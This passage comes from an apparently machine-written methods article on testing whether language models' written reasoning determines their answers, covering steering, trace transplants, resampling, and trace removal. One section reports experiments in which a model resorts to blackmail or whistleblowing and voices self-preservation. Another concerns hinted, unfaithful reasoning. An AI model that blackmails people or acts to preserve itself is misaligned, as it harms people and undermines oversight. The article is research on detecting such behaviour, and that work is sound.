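Testing only strengths 0 and 4 would show no difference between the two. At strength 2, 100 runs would usually be enough to tell them apart. A sudden switch would be evidence for a settled answer, although a steep but smooth curve can look like a switch if the tested strengths are too far apart.

A smooth shift would be evidence against a single settled answer, but it would fit both of the other accounts. In the earlier example, a model weighs three considerations, each favourable with probability 0.64. If steering steadily shifts the log-odds of each being favourable until that probability is 0.36, the log-odds of the verdict also move in an almost straight line, from about 0.87 to −0.87. To tell those two accounts apart, the experimenter would have to find out whether the edit works by changing what the trace contains.

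If the edit has no effect, the answer may form during reasoning and override the initial edit. But the vector may also be a poor one, or the edit may be too weak to change a firmly settled answer. Testing the same edit when the model has to answer immediately can help distinguish these explanations. If the edit changes the immediate answer but not the answer given after reasoning, the vector works and the reasoning has probably undone its effect.

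### Smooth averages and sudden switches

Experimenters should plot flip rate against steering strength separately for each prompt. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B toward tool calls on When2Call, the flip rates were 16%, 38% and 62% at increasing strengths. The corresponding log-odds of −1.66, −0.49 and 0.49 are close to a straight line, as they would be if steering had shifted the odds of every prompt together. But the flip rates would be the same if, out of every 100 prompts, 16 switched permanently by the lowest strength, another 22 by the middle one and another 24 by the highest. One steered answer per prompt at each strength isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

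Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their equation to averages over many prompts. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines a widely used measure, steerability, as the slope of a line fitted to average scores at different steering strengths, and warns that averages lose information about individual prompts. Scores for some prompts can move in the wrong direction without the average showing it, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) counts those prompts separately.

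Running each prompt 20 times would reveal sudden switches. Suppose 100 hiring prompts each start with a 0.70 probability of "yes", and the average falls to 0.50 at some strength of the intervention. If every prompt has shifted to 0.50, the measured shares of "yes" should have a standard deviation of about 0.11 across prompts. If half the prompts are still at 0.70 and half have switched to 0.30, the standard deviation should be about 0.22.

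The strengths also need to cover a wide range. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effects of the same vectors in ordinary chats and in tool-using agents. In all five cases that Pinto scored, the effect was larger in the agent at some strengths and larger in the chat at others, so testing only one strength would have been misleading. In a case that Pinto excluded, the effect in the agent rose almost to its maximum and then vanished at the next strength, as the output became incoherent. Because of this collapse, the fitted curve showed a large but false difference between the two settings. For the hiring prompts, random vectors of the same length would help show where damage begins, and the experimenter should leave out any strengths beyond that point.

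## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

An experimenter can also leave the activations alone and change the text, by transplanting a trace into another prompt or model. Suppose the first model answers the employer's prompt with "yes" in 70% of runs and a second model does so in 40%. The experimenter gives the second model the prompt followed by each of the first model's 100 traces in turn. If the prompt alone sets the second model's odds, about 40 of the answers should be "yes". If the content of a trace decides the answer, the second model should give the same answer the first model gave after that trace, so about 70 should be "yes".

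However, most finished traces include a verdict, and a model given a trace containing "so I would invite this applicant" will usually repeat that verdict. The second model would then answer "yes" about 70 times even if the first model had drawn each verdict at random and the rest of its reasoning had made no difference. A transplant is therefore informative only if the experimenter cuts the trace before the verdict or makes the reasoning and the stated verdict disagree.

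### Traces that state their own answer

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave traces from three open-weight models to four weaker ones. They divided each trace into ten parts and supplied increasingly long portions from its beginning. The receiving model had to answer at once in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the models that had to answer at once mostly copied the answer from the trace. In 94.5% of cases, their first correct answer came at or after the point where the trace stated it. When the models could continue reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before that point, so an unfinished trace seems to help a model that can build on it. But each model made a new attempt at every trace length, and the four models could solve 16% to 46% of the problems unaided, so some of the early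 successes would have happened without the trace.

*The Last Word Often Wins* reports a test in which the steps and the stated answer disagree. Two small models read worked solutions to school maths problems. The solutions had errors in the steps, in the final answer line, or in both. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

| Steps | Final answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
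|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line affected the models' answers far more than the steps did. The models could use the steps, though, because without any answer line the 3B model solved 58% of a similar set of problems, compared with 6% from the question alone. The answer's position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last line, but only 2% when it appeared in a header above the question.

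Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 followed a wrong last line less often, 6% of the time at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3-14B still followed it 48% of the time, so size is not the only factor. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes cases in which a model read a frontier model's trace that already stated the correct answer, but gave a different one.

These results concern how a model reads a finished trace. They don't show that the steps had no effect on the answer when the model wrote them, because the steps may have produced the answer line that later overrides them.

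### Seven models reading one another's traces

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, exchanged reasoning traces among seven open-weight reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The questions asked whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. Each question came with the judgments of 100 people, who often disagreed. For all 49 combinations of a model reading a trace and a model that wrote it, the researchers measured the reading model's accuracy and how far its probabilities for the options diverged from the shares of people who chose each one.

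They then split the differences among the 49 averages into a part due to the reading model i, a part due to the source of the trace j, and a remainder:

y_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + ε_ij

On MNLI, one of three sets of questions, the trace accounted for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy. All seven models scored 64.4% when they read Qwen's traces and 60.9% when they read Olmo's. The model reading the trace accounted for 83.3% of the variance in divergence from the human judgments, and the trace accounted for 8.7%. The divergences ranged only from 0.070 to 0.086.

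Chen and colleagues also cut the traces at ten points and asked for an immediate answer at each. The table shows the percentage of variance due to the trace.

| Part of trace read | Accuracy, MNLI | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, αNLI | Divergence, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 32.4 | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 38.3 | 33.2 | 76.2 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 65.2 | 43.9 | 83.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 8.7 |

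On MNLI and SNLI, the trace's share of the variance in accuracy jumps in the last tenth of the trace. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the explicit conclusions that end most traces, such as "Therefore, A is correct", though they did not test traces without them. On αNLI, which has only two options, the trace's share was already dominant well before the end. The reasoning may have influenced the answer more there, or the answer may have appeared earlier in the traces.

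### Answer probabilities after one trace

Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow the trace for the final choice but fall back on their own preferences when they spread probability over the other options. The distribution they measured is not the kind that produces the employer's 70 to 30 split, so the 83% figure does not clearly support the settled distribution account.

The employer's split is an average over many traces, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer token after one finished trace. These can differ greatly. Suppose every finished trace leaves the probability of "yes" at either 0.99 or 0.01, and about 70% of traces leave it at 0.99. The overall share of "yes" is then about 70%, but no single trace ends with odds close to 70 to 30. The total variance of the answer is 0.21. About 0.01 of that remains after the trace, and the rest, about 95% of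 the total, comes from differences between traces.

Their probabilities also differ from those used in sampling, because they divided each option's raw score by the sum of the scores instead of applying a softmax. If the scores for three options were 20, 15 and 12, their method would give 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, whereas sampling at a temperature of 1 would choose the first option more than 99% of the time. They got a similar result when they repeated the analysis with a softmax, but at a temperature of 10, which also flattens the probabilities heavily.

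So the 83% describes how models rank and weight options that they would almost never choose once the trace is complete. A model could keep those habits whether its verdict came from a random draw or from careful reasoning. The 99.5% doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since under both the reading model would get the answer from the stated conclusion. A more direct test would sample many traces per question from each model, measure how often each answer comes up, then cut the traces off before their conclusions and swap them between models. Each model would have to finish the other's reasoning, which would show whether the shares of answers depend on the traces or on the models reading them.

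### Reasoning written under a hint

Macar and colleagues came closer to this design by moving traces between two versions of a prompt. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The hinted answer was always wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common over 100 runs. For each, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

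They then took the text of each trace up to the end of each sentence, placed it after the prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. This is prefix resampling, except that the prefix was written under a different prompt. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The bias was therefore present in the text itself.

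The share had to rise somewhat, because every selected trace ended in the hinted answer, so the shape of the rise is more informative. If the hinted model had sampled the answer early and stated it, the share should have jumped near the beginning. With 100 continuations per point, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, so a large jump would have been visible.

Macar and colleagues call this process nudged reasoning. The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step, and together these choices shift the answer. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

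A small bias can have a large effect in this way. Suppose each of the employer's traces lists 25 minor points about an applicant, each equally likely to count for or against them, and the majority decides the answer. About half the runs will end in "yes". If something in the prompt raises the probability that each point is favourable from 0.50 to 0.55, the share of "yes" rises to about 69%.

Nudged reasoning is a case between a settled distribution and an answer formed entirely by neutral deliberation. The model's state before the trace already favours one answer, so a probe could predict the odds fairly well. But the bias affects the answer through the content of the trace, so replacing that content should change the answer, contrary to the settled distribution account.

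The experiment doesn't rule out post-hoc reasoning. A model that had settled on the hinted answer could write a one-sided case for it, and each sentence would make a model without the hint somewhat more likely to give that answer. Macar and colleagues accept that their findings partly reflect this, but they favor the view that the reasoning is biased but genuine, partly because such hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. Continuing each trace with the hint still in place would help test this, because if the model had settled on the hinted answer, nearly all continuations should reach it from the first sentence onward.

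The hiring prompts, which varied only the applicant's name and email address, showed a similar pattern. Sentences that made "no" more likely, such as those calling the applicant overqualified, appeared at different rates for Black female and White male names. The correlation between a sentence type's effect and this difference in frequency was modest, at 0.25. In a separate regression, the sentences in the trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the verdict. That figure may overstate the reasoning's causal effect, because a model already likely to answer "no" would also write more unfavourable sentences.

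### Text the model would not have written

Inserted text can have little effect because it doesn't fit the reasoning around it. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's traces in other contexts. All three kinds changed the outcome very little on average.

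They also sampled sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing. The sampled sentences may also have been more specific or more decisive than the others, so their fit with the model's own reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

A weak effect from foreign text is therefore poor evidence that a model's own reasoning has no influence. The strong effects in Chen and colleagues' exchange don't contradict this, because their models were given complete traces with conclusions and had to answer immediately. A model given one odd sentence can continue with text that ignores or rebuts it.

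Sentences the model writes itself can also have little effect on its answer. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that formed a plan had more. To measure this, Macar and colleagues had to remove the same idea repeatedly, because a model often restates a deleted idea later in the trace. An experimenter who deletes a sentence only once may wrongly conclude that its content was irrelevant.

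### Removing or replacing the trace

For each of their five instruction-tuned models and four tasks, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers, replaced the whole reasoning trace with an ellipsis, and asked for the answer again. In a second test, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Answers changed after removal | Answers changed after substitution |
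|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models usually form an answer before writing the trace but can abandon it when the text supports a different one. The removal results show that the models rarely needed the trace to reach the same answer, but the trace may still have played a part when it was present, since a model may be able to reach an answer both immediately and by reasoning.

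As with steering, these figures need a baseline from ordinary reruns, since some answers would change by chance. Where almost nothing changed, as with social behaviour, the answers probably varied very little to begin with, so there was little variation to explain.

The result also depends on how the reasoning is removed. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 83.2% of logical deduction questions correctly with reasoning and 72.4% when told to answer without it. At least 13% of its correct answers should therefore have depended on reasoning, yet none of the 50 answers changed when the trace was replaced with an ellipsis. If both methods removed the same thing, the chance of seeing no changes would be about one in a thousand. Cox and colleagues point out that the prompt in the ellipsis test still contained worked examples with full reasoning, which may have made the questions easier.

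Substitution is harder to reconcile with a settled distribution. If the content of the reasoning did not affect the odds, editing it should have changed no more answers than a rerun would. On anachronisms, where the earlier probes were nearly perfect and removal changed few answers, substitution changed more than half. But the edited text often implied an answer, which the models may have copied. The test also shows only that text can override a model's leaning, and a model's own text may seldom conflict with that leaning.

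Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small language models on synthetic maths problems, each paired with the worked solution to a different problem. The models learned to write irrelevant solutions that could not justify their answers, yet they answered 82% of new problems correctly. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%.

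On short problems, these models must have computed the answer without a valid written derivation. On longer problems they largely failed to do this, while a model trained on correct solutions still solved 99% of problems with fifteen operations. The training was artificial, but the result suggests that written steps matter most when the network can't do the whole calculation internally. A hiring verdict needs no long calculation, so a model could easily reach one without relying on its trace.

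### The same prompt with and without reasoning

The most direct comparison is to run the employer's prompt 100 times with reasoning and 100 times without, then compare the shares of "yes". Getting a model to answer without reasoning is surprisingly hard. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared asking for an answer alone with forcing one, which meant writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens. Even when the instructions forbade any working, 29 open-weight models wrote longer answers about a third of the time.

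Asking a current commercial model for a direct answer can give very different results from forcing one. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of a set of competition maths questions when asked only for the answer. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to raise its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over those answers, but by 16.0 points over forced ones. An experimenter who only asked for a direct answer could therefore find similar results in both conditions because the model had reasoned in both. Ariel and colleagues add that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

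Answering without reasoning should be easier when the answer is a yes/no verdict. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B more readily answered maths questions without reasoning when it had to check a proposed answer than when it had to produce one.

Suppose the employer makes the model answer without reasoning and again gets 70% "yes". This would show that reasoning did not noticeably change the overall odds on that prompt, as the settled distribution account predicts, but the content of each trace could still have determined its answer. The model might base a direct answer on one consideration that is favourable 70% of the time, and follow the majority of three considerations when it reasons, as in the earlier example. Both methods give "yes" in about 70% of runs, but when the model reasons, the reasoning decides every verdict.

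Equal rates with and without reasoning can be even less informative when they are averaged across a set of prompts. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports on agents that choose products on a screen. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time, with or without reasoning, but the balanced design would produce that result anyway. When the nudge was preselecting the target, agents chose it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with extensive reasoning. When the nudge was social influence, the figures were 96% and 98%. Averaging the two nudges would reduce the gap to 2 points and hide that reasoning lowered the rate for one nudge and raised it for the other.

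A clear difference between the conditions would be evidence against the odds staying fixed during the reasoning, but only if forcing an answer doesn't introduce its own bias, which it sometimes does. In *WearableQA* (2026), a benchmark of health questions, Llama-3.2-3B chose the same letter 51% of the time when it answered directly, although each letter was correct equally often. With reasoning, its choices were spread almost evenly. The direct answers probably reflected a bias toward that letter more than the content of the questions. The employer can check for a similar bias by listing "yes" first in half of the runs and "no" first in the other half, then comparing the two conditions separately for each order.
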